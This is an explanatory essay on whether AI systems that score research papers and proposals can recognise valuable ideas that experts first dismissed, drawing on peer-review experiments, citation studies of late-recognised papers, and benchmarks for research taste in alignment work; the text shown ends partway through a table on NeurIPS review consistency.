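# Can automated research evaluators recognise valuable ideas that human consensus initially dismisses?

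## What the question asks and why alignment research raises it

An automated research evaluator is an AI system that scores, ranks or filters papers, research proposals or ideas. Most are large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can read a manuscript and write a judgement of it. Human experts often agree about a piece of work when it appears, and this consensus occasionally dismisses work that later proves valuable. As AI systems take over part of the judging, it matters whether they would recognise such work or dismiss it too.

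Word2vec is a well-known case, though less clear-cut than people usually present it. The method turns words into lists of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) proposed the two original versions of the method. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), then holding its first meeting, rejected the paper, according to Tomas Mikolov's own account, published by CIIRC, the Prague institute where Mikolov leads a team. ICLR's *Conference Proceedings* page is consistent with this account, as word2vec is not among the 24 accepted papers it lists. The computer science bibliography dblp does list the paper as a poster, on its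 page *ICLR Workshop Track 2013*. So ICLR kept the paper off the main programme, but people at the meeting could still see the poster and ask about it.

Ten years later NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, gave its Test of Time Award to the follow-up word2vec paper, "Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality", which by then had more than 40,000 citations (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*). NeurIPS had accepted the follow-up in 2013, the same year ICLR rejected the original paper.

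NeurIPS has put the follow-up's reviews online. One reviewer called it a good paper. Another thought it deserved acceptance but added, "I would not call the contributions significantly original". Two of the three objected to a table that compared word2vec with older methods, because word2vec had trained on far more text, up to 30 times as much by one reviewer's estimate. The authors replied that their method could use far more text because it ran so much faster. The reviewers were right that the table was unfair as a comparison of methods, but they missed what the authors saw, that this speed would make word2vec useful.

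One committee failed to recognise a valuable paper and another accepted its sequel within months, but there is no sign in the record that anyone foresaw 40,000 citations. Mikolov concluded that it is hard for reviewers to predict a paper's future impact, which seems about right.

There are other such stories. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls on machine learning conferences to open a track for refutations and critiques, collects several:

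- NeurIPS rejected knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a large one, in 2014.
- ICLR at first rejected Adam, now a very common method for adjusting a network during training, and then overturned its own decision.
- ICLR rejected distributed Shampoo, another training method, in 2021. It later won a track of AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms.
- NeurIPS rejected a paper in 2024 that went on to win a best paper award at ICLR in 2025. Its senior author said the key contributions had not changed significantly in between.

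These stories don't show how often rejections are mistaken. They leave out valuable ideas that were abandoned after rejection, and nobody collects the thousands of rejections that were correct.

### Reviewers, human and machine

In peer review, a conference, journal or funder sends each submission to a few experts in the area. At ICLR, reviewers give scores and written comments, the authors respond in a rebuttal, both sides may continue the discussion, and a senior "meta-reviewer" weighs the exchange and decides. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, studied more than 28,000 ICLR submissions and found that factors beyond scientific novelty significantly affected which were accepted. The volume of ICLR submissions has become hard to handle, rising from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, according to Huang (2026) in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*.

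A language model can stand in for a human at almost any point of this process. Given the text and a set of criteria, it returns a number, a choice between two submissions, or a full written review. Some developers use a general-purpose model without further training, while others train one on past reviews and decisions. The model's target is whatever they train or test it to match, such as review scores or citations.

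How much harm a mistaken verdict does depends on how the evaluator is used. If it filters submissions before any person reads them, a wrongly rejected submission is lost unless someone audits the discards. If it ranks submissions, anything below the point where the budget or the reader's patience runs out is effectively rejected. Mistakes do less harm when the model only writes comments, because authors and reviewers can ignore the bad ones. A model might be good at finding errors in a proof and still be a poor choice for deciding which proofs people should read.

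Human dismissal also takes different forms, which affect what researchers can study afterwards. A rejected paper has a dated decision against it, often with scores and reasons. An ignored paper may have passed review easily and then found no readers. The extreme cases are "sleeping beauties", papers that hardly anyone cites for years and many people cite later. A paper can be rejected without ever being ignored, as word2vec was. A proposal that experts rank low may have no critics, because everyone thought it was fine but preferred something else. This last kind is probably the hardest to study, since funders have little reason to follow what happens to proposals that narrowly miss out on funding.

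### Counting the misses

A false negative is a valuable idea that the evaluator rejects or ranks low, and a false positive is a worthless one that it accepts. When valuable ideas are rare, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well an evaluator avoids false negatives. Suppose 5 proposals in 100 are valuable. An evaluator that rejects all 100 is right 95% of the time but misses all five. An evaluator that accepts 20, including 3 of the valuable ones, is right only 81% of the time (3 correct acceptances and 78 correct rejections), yet most people running a grant programme would much prefer it. Accepting every proposal would eliminate false negatives but leave no selection, so any claim about false negatives needs to include the number of proposals the evaluator accepted.

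All of this presupposes that someone knows which proposals were valuable. In practice researchers use one of three yardsticks.

The easiest way to test an evaluator is to check whether it agrees with present experts. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) describes TasteBench, a test in which a model sees two items and picks the better one under written criteria. The model's answer is correct if it matches the choice of the majority of expert raters.

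Citations take years to accumulate, and they measure attention as much as merit. Word2vec came with working code that anyone could download, which surely helped its citation count and which no reviewer could have inferred from the manuscript's argument. Rejection can also depress citations by making a paper harder to find or less respectable to cite. Still, citations come after the reviewers' decision and can contradict it.

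Later results come closest to what people mean by an idea being right, because they show whether it worked when someone tried it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses results to judge how well a model designs experiments. The model chooses which experiments to run on a fixed research problem, and a separate coding agent runs them. If the model reaches a human expert's score with half the expert's computing power, it counts as having twice the expert's taste. The test leaves out the choice of problem, which is the stage where ideas are usually dismissed. Results are also unavailable for proposals that were never funded.

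These measures can be almost unrelated. Huang compared ICLR review scores with a measure of how much each paper later redirected research and found essentially no correlation (at most 0.005 in either direction).

### Why agreement with experts can mislead

Take a test made of pairs, where the evaluator must say which of two ideas is better. Let *e* be the share of pairs on which the experts are wrong. Let *a* be how often the evaluator sides with the experts when they are right, and *b* how often it sides with them when they are wrong. With only two possible answers, disagreeing with a wrong verdict means being right, so:

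- agreement with experts = (1 − *e*)*a* + *eb*
- share of pairs actually right = (1 − *e*)*a* + *e*(1 − *b*)

Suppose the experts are wrong on one pair in ten. An evaluator that always agrees with them (*a* = *b* = 1) scores 100% on agreement and is right on 90% of pairs, but it is wrong on every pair the experts got wrong. An evaluator that is always right (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) scores only 90% on agreement, so the benchmark ranks it below the first. A third evaluator, which departs from the experts at random on one pair in ten (*a* = *b* = 0.9), also scores 90% on agreement. The benchmark therefore cannot distinguish it from the evaluator that is always right, even though it is right on only 82% of pairs, fewer than the experts.

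For ideas that the consensus wrongly dismisses, *b* is the number that matters. A test of agreement with experts can't measure it, because the test has no record of which expert verdicts were wrong. Such tests are still useful, since experts are right about a great deal and an evaluator that agrees with them no more often than chance is probably a poor one. Agreement is therefore decent evidence of ordinary competence, but very weak evidence of how well an evaluator judges the ideas that experts get wrong.

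### Three ways of keeping score

Most studies of automated evaluators report one of three numbers, and each is easy to work out by hand.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the evaluator picks the item that the target marks as better. Suppose the target ranks four papers A, B, C, D and the evaluator ranks them A, C, B, D. The evaluator gets five of the six pairs right, missing only B against C, so its pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Random guessing would score 50% on average.

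Rank correlation measures how closely two whole orderings match, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). The usual version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's two positions. In the same example, B and C are each one place off, so Σ*d*² = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

AUC ("area under the curve") suits yes-or-no targets. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose an evaluator gave scores of 8 and 4 to two papers that turned out to be important, and 6, 5 and 3 to three that didn't. The 8 is higher than all three unimportant papers' scores and the 4 is higher than only one, so the important paper scores higher in four of the six pairs, an AUC of 0.67.

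An evaluator can have a respectable average score and still miss the kind of valuable idea this question is about. If it ranks ten papers perfectly except that it puts the best one last, it gets 36 of 45 pairs right, a pairwise accuracy of 80%, and its rank correlation is still 0.45. But if the best paper is the only one counted as a positive case, the AUC is 0.

### Why developers want AI to judge alignment proposals

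Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and it has more ideas than people to assess them. The first funding round of the Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and has announced a first 60 grantees. AI may soon add to the number of ideas that need assessing. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) starts from the worry that frontier models already help to develop their successors, and asks whether they can help alignment researchers in the same way. *Alignment is not solved* describes the goal as a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people can trust to do it. Such a model would have to choose what to work on, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) points out that a poor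 initial direction can waste a lot of time and money.

The other reason is that much of this research produces no score. When researchers at Anthropic set AI agents to reducing deception and similar failures, they could use existing public benchmarks to see whether the agents had succeeded. But researchers have no known answers against which to check a forecast of the risks from systems that don't exist yet, or a claim about what a model believes or intends. For such work, Baig and colleagues use human judgement as the ground truth, and their benchmark, TASTE, scores models by how often they agree with experienced safety researchers. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one participant defends this choice by arguing that tests with crisp metrics are easier to build, so developers will build them and train against them anyway, and by default models will improve at the research that is easy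 to check.

That is a fair reason to want such a benchmark, but it also means that alignment research relies most on expert agreement where citations and results are least able to correct it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that work on hard-to-supervise problems will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, whether people or AI agents that learned from people do the work. An evaluator that learned from the same people could easily share such an error. It would then approve a proposal that rests on a flawed assumption and mark down one that questions it, and no failed experiment would expose either mistake.

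*Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it, and notes that most real evaluation mixes the two. Similarly, a lab could check an evaluator's record on ideas whose results are known before trusting it on ideas whose results may never come. The essay also points out, as partial reassurance, that evaluation problems hold up automation in other fields, so many people will have reason to solve them. That reassurance seems weak to me for wrongly dismissed ideas, because a company soon notices when its evaluator approves things that don't work, but may never notice what the evaluator turned away.

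## What publication records show about late recognition and rejected work

Journals and funders rarely find out what happened to the work they rejected. Other people can find out from citation databases, at least when the work was eventually published. These databases also contain papers that passed review easily and then went almost unread for decades.

### From premature discoveries to sleeping beauties

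Sociologists collected cases of neglected discoveries before anyone could count them. In 1961 Bernard Barber blamed scientists for resisting ideas that went against current fashion or came from people of the wrong specialism or standing, as Mir and Ausloos recount in *Forsaking your own* (2025). In 1972 Gunther Stent argued instead that some discoveries are premature, meaning that people cannot yet connect them logically to what they already accept, so they do nothing with them. Stent's example was the discovery that DNA carries heredity.

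If Barber was right, an automated evaluator that never sees the author's name and has no career to protect could do better than the experts. But if Stent was right, an evaluator with the same knowledge as the experts would do no better, however fair it was. Both explanations are probably partly right, and citation records alone can't separate them.

Eugene Garfield, who owned the Science Citation Index, then the only database of who cites whom, was the first to study late recognition by counting citations. In 1970 he published a note disputing the story that everyone had ignored Gregor Mendel's work on heredity for decades, which was the standard example of late recognition. In 1980 he introduced the term "delayed recognition", and he eventually gave it a numerical test. A paper qualified if it had at most 10 citations by the time it was ten years old and ten times as many by the time it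 was twenty.

By 2004 Garfield had become sceptical about late recognition. He and Wolfgang Glänzel examined about half a million papers from 1980 and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. In the same year Anthony van Raan renamed late-recognised papers "sleeping beauties", and interest in them grew quickly. Van Raan described each case by how long the paper slept, how few citations it got while asleep and how many it got in the four years after waking.

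Garfield's 1980 article is a borderline case. Other people cited it only 10 times in 25 years, then 20 times between 2007 and 2010. Mir and Ausloos count it as a sleeping beauty by van Raan's test, though a weak one. It fails both parts of Garfield's own test, because it had 21 citations by 1990, 16 of them from Garfield, and received only four in the next decade, far short of a tenfold rise. When two reasonable definitions disagree about the same paper, any count of such papers will depend heavily on the chosen thresholds.

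### The beauty coefficient

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) dropped the thresholds in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*. Their "beauty coefficient" *B* compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its most-cited year. Citations that rise steadily stay close to the line, while a sleeping beauty's citations stay far below it and then jump.

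Let *c*(*t*) be the citations a paper receives at age *t*, and let *m* be the age at which yearly citations peak. The line is

- ℓ(*t*) = *c*(0) + (*c*(*m*) − *c*(0)) × *t*/*m*

and the coefficient adds up the gaps between the line and the actual citations, from age 0 to age *m*:

- *B* = Σ (ℓ(*t*) − *c*(*t*)) / max(1, *c*(*t*))

The division makes early citations count against a paper. A shortfall of 5 adds 5 to the total if the paper got no citations that year, but only 1 if it got 5. Using 1 as the minimum divisor avoids dividing by zero.

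Suppose a paper's yearly citations are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The peak comes at age 4, so a straight line from the first year to the peak rises by 2.5 citations a year.

| Age | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Line | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Contribution to *B* | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to *B* = 15. A paper with citations of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 has the same peak in the same year, but its *B* is about 0.2. If citations peak in the first year, *B* is 0 by definition, and if they rise quickly and then level off, *B* is negative. Ke and colleagues date the awakening to the age at which the paper's citations lie furthest from the line, which is 3 in the first example.

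For a paper with no citations before its peak year, the sum simplifies to *B* = *c*(*m*) × (*m* − 1)/2. The score doubles if the peak citation count doubles, and roughly doubles if the number of years before the peak does. A paper that has no citations for eight years and then peaks at 10 scores 35.

Ke and colleagues computed *B* for 22.4 million papers in the Web of Science, a large citation database, covering more than a century of natural and social science. The top 1% of papers score about 33 or higher, so the paper with eight silent years would barely qualify. Scores extend from there into the thousands, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. Chance alone doesn't produce scores this high. When the researchers randomly reshuffled citations among physics papers, preserving their order in time, the highest score was 30, whereas some real physics papers score above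 1,700.

The highest score, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on adsorption, the way dissolved substances stick to surfaces. Its awakening year is 2002. The top 15 also include Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data with many variables, and the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete. These examples give some reason to be suspicious of the measure, because statisticians used principal component analysis long before the Pearson paper's awakening year of 2002, and Einstein was not an overlooked scientist. *B* detects late citation, which can happen because people finally understood a paper or because a much larger literature started citing the original source of an idea already in wide use.

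### How often papers wake, and who wakes them

When Ke and colleagues describe sleeping beauties as far from exceptional, they mean that the extreme cases are at the end of a continuous range, not that late recognition is common.

Few papers that are rarely cited at first gain recognition later. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) examined medical papers from 1980 to 2007 that averaged at most one citation a year in their first five years. Over the next five years, 5,247 of them received at least five citations a year and about 4.3 million did not, so a little more than one in a thousand gained recognition. Recognition after a longer period of neglect was much rarer. Towards the end of the study period, the number of such papers fell with roughly the cube of the length of neglect, so doubling that length cut the number about eightfold. In physics, *Dormitory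 of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) found that, out of about a million papers neglected for ten years, 389 then averaged at least five citations a year for another ten.

Predicting that no neglected medical paper will later be heavily cited would be right about 99.9% of the time, but some of the misses would matter. Of the medical "sleeping beauties" (neglected papers that were later heavily cited) published in 2000, 57% ended up among the top 10% of that year's medical papers by citations. However, a paper only counts as a sleeping beauty if it is cited often in its second five years, which makes a high total likely anyway.

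Papers that are recognised late are often taken up by researchers in other disciplines. Ke and colleagues checked which disciplines cited the 1,000 papers with the highest coefficients. For about 80% of these papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. One example is a 1977 paper by Wayne Zachary on conflict in a small social group. Hardly anyone noticed it for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted its data as a standard test for algorithms that find communities in networks.

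It is hard to say that Zachary's reviewers or first readers missed anything, because the paper's later value depended on a kind of research that did not yet exist. No person or machine could have found that value by reading the manuscript. Other cases are more hopeful, because someone had already seen the value. More than half of van Raan's sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry and engineering were oriented towards applications. In medicine, van Raan and Winnink found that a growing share had been cited in a patent before scientists took notice of them. A model trained on work from many disciplines might identify an idea that seems dull in its own field but would be useful to engineers or to another field. This is a possible advantage over a specialist reviewer, though these records provide no test of it.

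### Do novel papers wait longer?

Researchers identify sleeping beauties after the fact by their citations. A cleaner approach is to mark papers as novel when they appear, without looking at how they later fared, and then track what happens to them.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, measured the novelty of 1,056,936 research articles from 2001. They counted a paper as making a new combination if its reference list included two journals that no earlier paper had cited together. A combination added more to the paper's score when the two journals had little in common. For example, a paper that cited a journal of soil chemistry and one on medieval trade would score highly if no earlier paper had cited both. Only 11% of papers made any new combination. The researchers called a paper "highly novel" if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

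Highly novel papers were riskier. Over 14 years, their citations were 15% more dispersed than those of comparable papers with no new combinations. Their odds of reaching the top 1% most cited in their field and year were 40% higher. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of getting there, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance, so the vast majority of highly novel papers still don't.

Novel papers also took longer to gain recognition. In the first three years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited. From the fourth year they were more likely, and the gap kept growing. Moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to gain a significant advantage. As with the sleeping beauties, the extra attention came from other fields. Novel papers were more likely to become highly cited there, but not necessarily in their own field.

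This is probably the strongest evidence in the citation records that experts initially undervalue a recognisable kind of work. An evaluator trained to predict citation counts two or three years after publication will therefore learn to give novel papers lower scores, and its developers will regard those scores as accurate.

Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel papers appeared in journals with Impact Factors 18% lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers. Impact Factor measures how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. They take this as a sign that highly novel papers have trouble getting into leading journals. That might be so, but their data contain only published papers, and researchers may have sent unusual work to less prominent journals in the first place.

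### The disruption index

Citation counts don't distinguish a useful refinement of an old method from a paper that makes the method obsolete. The disruption index is designed to do so, on the assumption that when a paper replaces earlier work, later authors will cite it and stop citing the works it built on.

To compute the index, sort later papers into those that cite the paper but none of its references (*N*ᵢ of them), those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references (*N*ⱼ), and those that cite its references but not the paper (*N*ₖ). Then

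- *D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ)

*D* ranges from −1, where everyone who cites the paper also cites its references, to 1, where nobody cites the references any more. Suppose two later papers cite the paper but not its references, one cites both, and no others cite the references. Then *D* = (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. If seven more papers cite the references but not the paper, *D* drops to (2 − 1)/10 = 0.1.

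Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, use the same small count to make a fair objection: three citing papers are enough for a clearly positive score, and nobody would call such a paper a breakthrough. The index has other known artefacts:

- **Missing references.** A paper with no recorded references scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it, since *N*ⱼ and *N*ₖ must both be 0. Databases often lack the references of older papers. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, describe a reanalysis by Holst and colleagues in which these gaps were enough to create a decline in disruption over time that a paper in *Nature* had reported in 2023.
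- **Longer reference lists.** Each extra reference brings in more papers that might cite it without citing the new work, which raises *N*ₖ and pulls *D* towards 0. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA has 6 references and scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome has 452 and scores −0.017. It is unclear how much of that difference has anything to do with science.
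- **Simultaneous discoveries.** Two groups may make the same breakthrough, with one paper citing the other. Later authors cite both, and the index then counts them as relying on the citing paper's references. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports numerous breakthroughs that this effect had hidden.

Small changes in the data can also reverse a result. The index had scored review articles as less disruptive than the papers they review, as expected. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) revisits that comparison and reports that removing less than 2.5% of the observations made the reviews score as slightly more disruptive.

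Larrègue and Gingras applied the index to countries, using data from a 2026 *Science* paper on ageing and disruption. Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with 57.5% and 56% of their articles scoring above zero, compared with 26.9% for China. One explanation they offer is that authors in small research systems replace internationally known references with local ones.

The underlying problem, as *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) explains, is that the index infers relationships between ideas from relationships between citations, and many citations don't reflect any debt to an idea. The index may still be useful for comparing papers of the same year and field with similar reference lists. But it seems like a bad target for an automated evaluator, because a model could predict it quite well by giving higher scores to manuscripts with few references.

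### What became of rejected manuscripts

The papers discussed so far may never have been dismissed. The best-known evidence about work that experts did reject comes from Kyle Siler and colleagues, who traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*, as Physics Today reported in *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014). The journals published 62 and rejected 946, of which 757 later came out elsewhere. The journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited manuscripts, and editors had turned down 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

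This result, often quoted as damning, suggests that the editors had little or no ability to pick out the very top papers. It doesn't show that they had a particular dislike of important work, because the three journals accepted only 62 of the 819 manuscripts that were eventually published, fewer than 8%. Someone choosing 62 at random would expect to catch about one of the top 14, and would miss all of them about one time in three. The evidence that editors couldn't identify the top papers is stronger because publication in *The Lancet* presumably brings extra citations, and even with that help none of the accepted papers reached the top 14.

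Some of the desk rejections may also have been reasonable decisions about scope, because an excellent biotechnology paper can be unsuitable for a journal that clinicians read.

Lower down the ranking the journals did better, as manuscripts with more enthusiastic reviews generally went on to receive more citations. Other follow-ups agree that rejected work does worse on average:

- In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, rejected manuscripts received 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them.
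- The *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* averaged 34.4 citations per article, while manuscripts that it rejected and other journals published averaged 13.7, according to *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*. The spread among the rejected ones was wide, with a standard deviation of 28.5, so some of them did very well.
- In economics, David Card and Stefano DellaVigna looked only at papers that leading journals had rejected, and found that those with better reviews still went on to collect more citations, as Matt Clancy explains in *What does peer review know?*

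The economics result is the most informative of the three because none of the papers compared benefited from appearing in the journal that reviewed them. The reviewers must have noticed something about the manuscripts, or at least about their authors.

The same reviewers can be good at judging papers on average and poor at judging those at the very top. Most of their work is separating weak manuscripts from decent ones, but a handful of papers receive a large share of all citations. An automated evaluator that copied these reviewers faithfully would have the same strength and weakness.

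### Grant scores

Grant panels have a harder job than journals because they judge research that hasn't been done yet. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, gives each application a percentile score (lower is better) and mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha followed more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, and found that grants with better peer-review scores had better results. A score about 10 points worse was associated with roughly 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer papers in the top 1%, even after they controlled for the applicant's publication record, previous grants and institution. The panels' scores therefore contained information that a funder couldn't get from reading CVs.

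Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, since NIH by then seldom funded anything worse. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. It predicted whether a grant would be above the median in citations with an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. If NIH could have funded only half of these grants and had chosen by score, a grant from the more cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% if NIH had chosen at random. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

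These findings conflict less than they appear to. Within the top 20 percentiles, each extra point was still associated with about 10 fewer citations on average, or nearly 100 over ten points, while the median grant received about 128. Fang and colleagues point out that some of this difference may come from the general rise in citations over the years. But individual grants vary so much around the average that the score is almost useless for predicting which of two good applications will do better. A funder with thousands of grants therefore gains something from following the scores, but the decision on any single unusual proposal near the cut-off is close to arbitrary. Huang's near-zero correlation between ICLR scores and later influence suggests that scores are also poor predictors for finished papers.

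Neither analysis covers rejected applications, where any false negatives would be. Li and Agha thought it unlikely that NIH systematically rejected high-potential work, because better scores went with more high-impact papers among the grants it funded. This extrapolates from funded grants to rejected ones. A panel could rank conventional proposals very well and still reject an occasional brilliant one, and nobody would see how it would have turned out.

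About 1% of the funded grants had scores worse than 50, and must have been funded because NIH staff overrode the ranking. Among these grants, unlike the rest, worse scores went with more citations. Li and Agha read this as a sign that the staff were good at finding applications that the panels had underrated. This is weak evidence, because the group is small and the data don't include the staff's reasons for choosing it. Still, it is a rare hint that someone could recognise panels' misses before the results were in.

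### Evidence that journals like novelty

If experts are biased against new ideas, novel manuscripts should do worse in review. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, tested this with confidential files from two biology journals, *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 47 physical science journals. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they had data on rejected as well as accepted manuscripts.

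They too measured novelty by pairs of journals in the reference list, but they scored how rare each pair was compared with what random citing would produce, and didn't require that it had never occurred before. They based a manuscript's novelty on its most unusual pairs and its "conventionality" on its typical pair. A manuscript can therefore score high on both if most of its pairs are journals often cited together and a few are not.

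The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth of manuscripts was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth. Reviewers showed no general preference for or against novelty, and they disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others. The preference for novel manuscripts came mainly from editors. At *Cell*, among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally, the editors' acceptance rate was 18.1 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth.

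But conventionality helped even more, with a gap of 19.9 points between the most and least conventional fifths. Manuscripts that cited a wide range of journals did slightly worse. The best strategy was apparently to put something unusual into an otherwise familiar paper. That is good news for most novel work, but less so for a proposal that starts from assumptions the field doesn't share, because the rest of it isn't familiar either.

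Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated novelty from published reference lists, so they had to leave out rejected manuscripts that they couldn't match to a later publication, including about half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions. If very novel manuscripts were more likely to go unmatched, the remaining sample would overstate journals' openness to novelty. However, in a subset of *Cell* submissions for which the researchers had the original files, novelty at submission still predicted acceptance.

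Journals seem to welcome novelty, but several studies of funding competitions find the opposite. Teplitskiy and colleagues favour an explanation from a theoretical model by Gross and Bergstrom, which doesn't require anyone to be biased. In the model, an idea can only change experts' minds if they doubted it at first. The person proposing the idea can't overcome that doubt before the research is done, so a reasonable panel scores it low. Once the author can show the results, the same experts, with the same liking for surprising findings, would accept the paper even though they would have rejected the proposal.

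If this is right, how evaluators treat finished papers is weak evidence of how they will treat proposals. It also means that a machine can't avoid the problem just by being unbiased, because given only a proposal, it would need a better reason than the panel had to predict that the surprising claim will turn out to be true.

A simpler explanation is that these studies measure different things. An unusual pair of journals in a reference list shows that an author has combined literatures that people normally keep apart, which reviewers may not object to. A paper that contradicts what reviewers believe can have an ordinary reference list, because it has to cite the work it disputes. Neither novelty study can identify such papers, which are the ones experts have most reason to dismiss.

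### What the records leave out

All of this evidence uses citations to measure value, but citations can overstate or understate it. Researchers cite a convenient method thousands of times whether or not it taught them anything, and a wrong claim can attract many citations from people refuting it. Researchers may also stop citing a correct result once everyone takes it for granted. In alignment research, a paper might be valuable because it persuaded a lab to abandon a bad plan, which no database would record.

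Citation records cannot identify valuable ideas that were never recognised, because a neglected paper that was right has the same citation history as one that was wrong. Rejected proposals are even harder to trace, since they often never lead to a paper. According to research that Teplitskiy and colleagues cite, researchers abandon between a third and a half of the proposals that funders reject, along with the lines of research behind them. Rejected manuscripts are more likely to leave a record. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* reports that 243 of the 331 articles rejected by the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* were published elsewhere, with an average delay of nearly nine months compared with the accepted ones. The citation record contains no information about the other 88.

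Rejection may also contribute to a paper's later success. Authors revise, add experiments and choose a more suitable journal, so the manuscript that people later admire may differ from the one reviewers saw. It is unclear how much this matters. Teplitskiy and colleagues mention several studies in which the core content of manuscripts changed little before publication and most changes were to framing and tone. The senior author on the paper that won an ICLR award after NeurIPS rejected it said much the same. But framing might decide whether a reader sees the point of an unfamiliar idea.

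A single recorded decision also cannot show whether the rejection was typical. Another set of reviewers might have accepted the same manuscript, so NeurIPS has run experiments in which two committees judge the same submissions. Adding reviewers would help a valuable paper that was rejected because of the particular reviewers it was assigned, but it would make rejection more certain for a valuable paper that nearly every expert would have rejected.

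*Nature* turned down Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces, as "too removed from reality". Famous cases like this don't show that rejection is a mark of originality because, like the stories about word2vec and Adam, they leave out the correct rejections. Calculating the share of rejections that were mistaken requires dividing the number of valuable rejected ideas by the number of all rejected ideas, and the anecdotes include only some of the valuable ones.

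Siler's medical manuscripts are one of the few cases where we know both how many highly cited papers were rejected and how many other papers were, at least among work that was eventually published. The three journals rejected the 14 most cited manuscripts, along with 743 others that were later published. An evaluator picking at random from these rejected manuscripts would have to read about 54 for each of the most cited ones it found.

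## Experiments on human reviewers

Reviewers can miss a valuable paper because of noise or shared error. With noise, reviewers disagree about the paper, so its acceptance depends on who happens to read it. With shared error, nearly all of them dislike it, so a new set of reviewers would make the same mistake.

Suppose half of all possible committees would accept one valuable paper, but only 2% would accept another. If three committees read each paper and one acceptance is enough, the first paper has an 88% chance of getting in (1 − 0.5³) and the second has a 6% chance (1 − 0.98³). Unlike publication records, experiments can distinguish these papers, either by giving the same work to several panels or by changing one feature of it and checking whether reviewers' scores move in the same direction.

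### One set of papers, two committees

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Cortes predicted that the committees would reach different decisions on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%. The committees disagreed on 26%, according to Cortes and Lawrence's *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

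In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe a larger version that they ran as programme chairs in 2021. They didn't tell the committees that there was an experiment or which papers had a duplicate. The results were much the same as before.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
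| Committees split | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split expected from random decisions | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

(The 580 include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews.)

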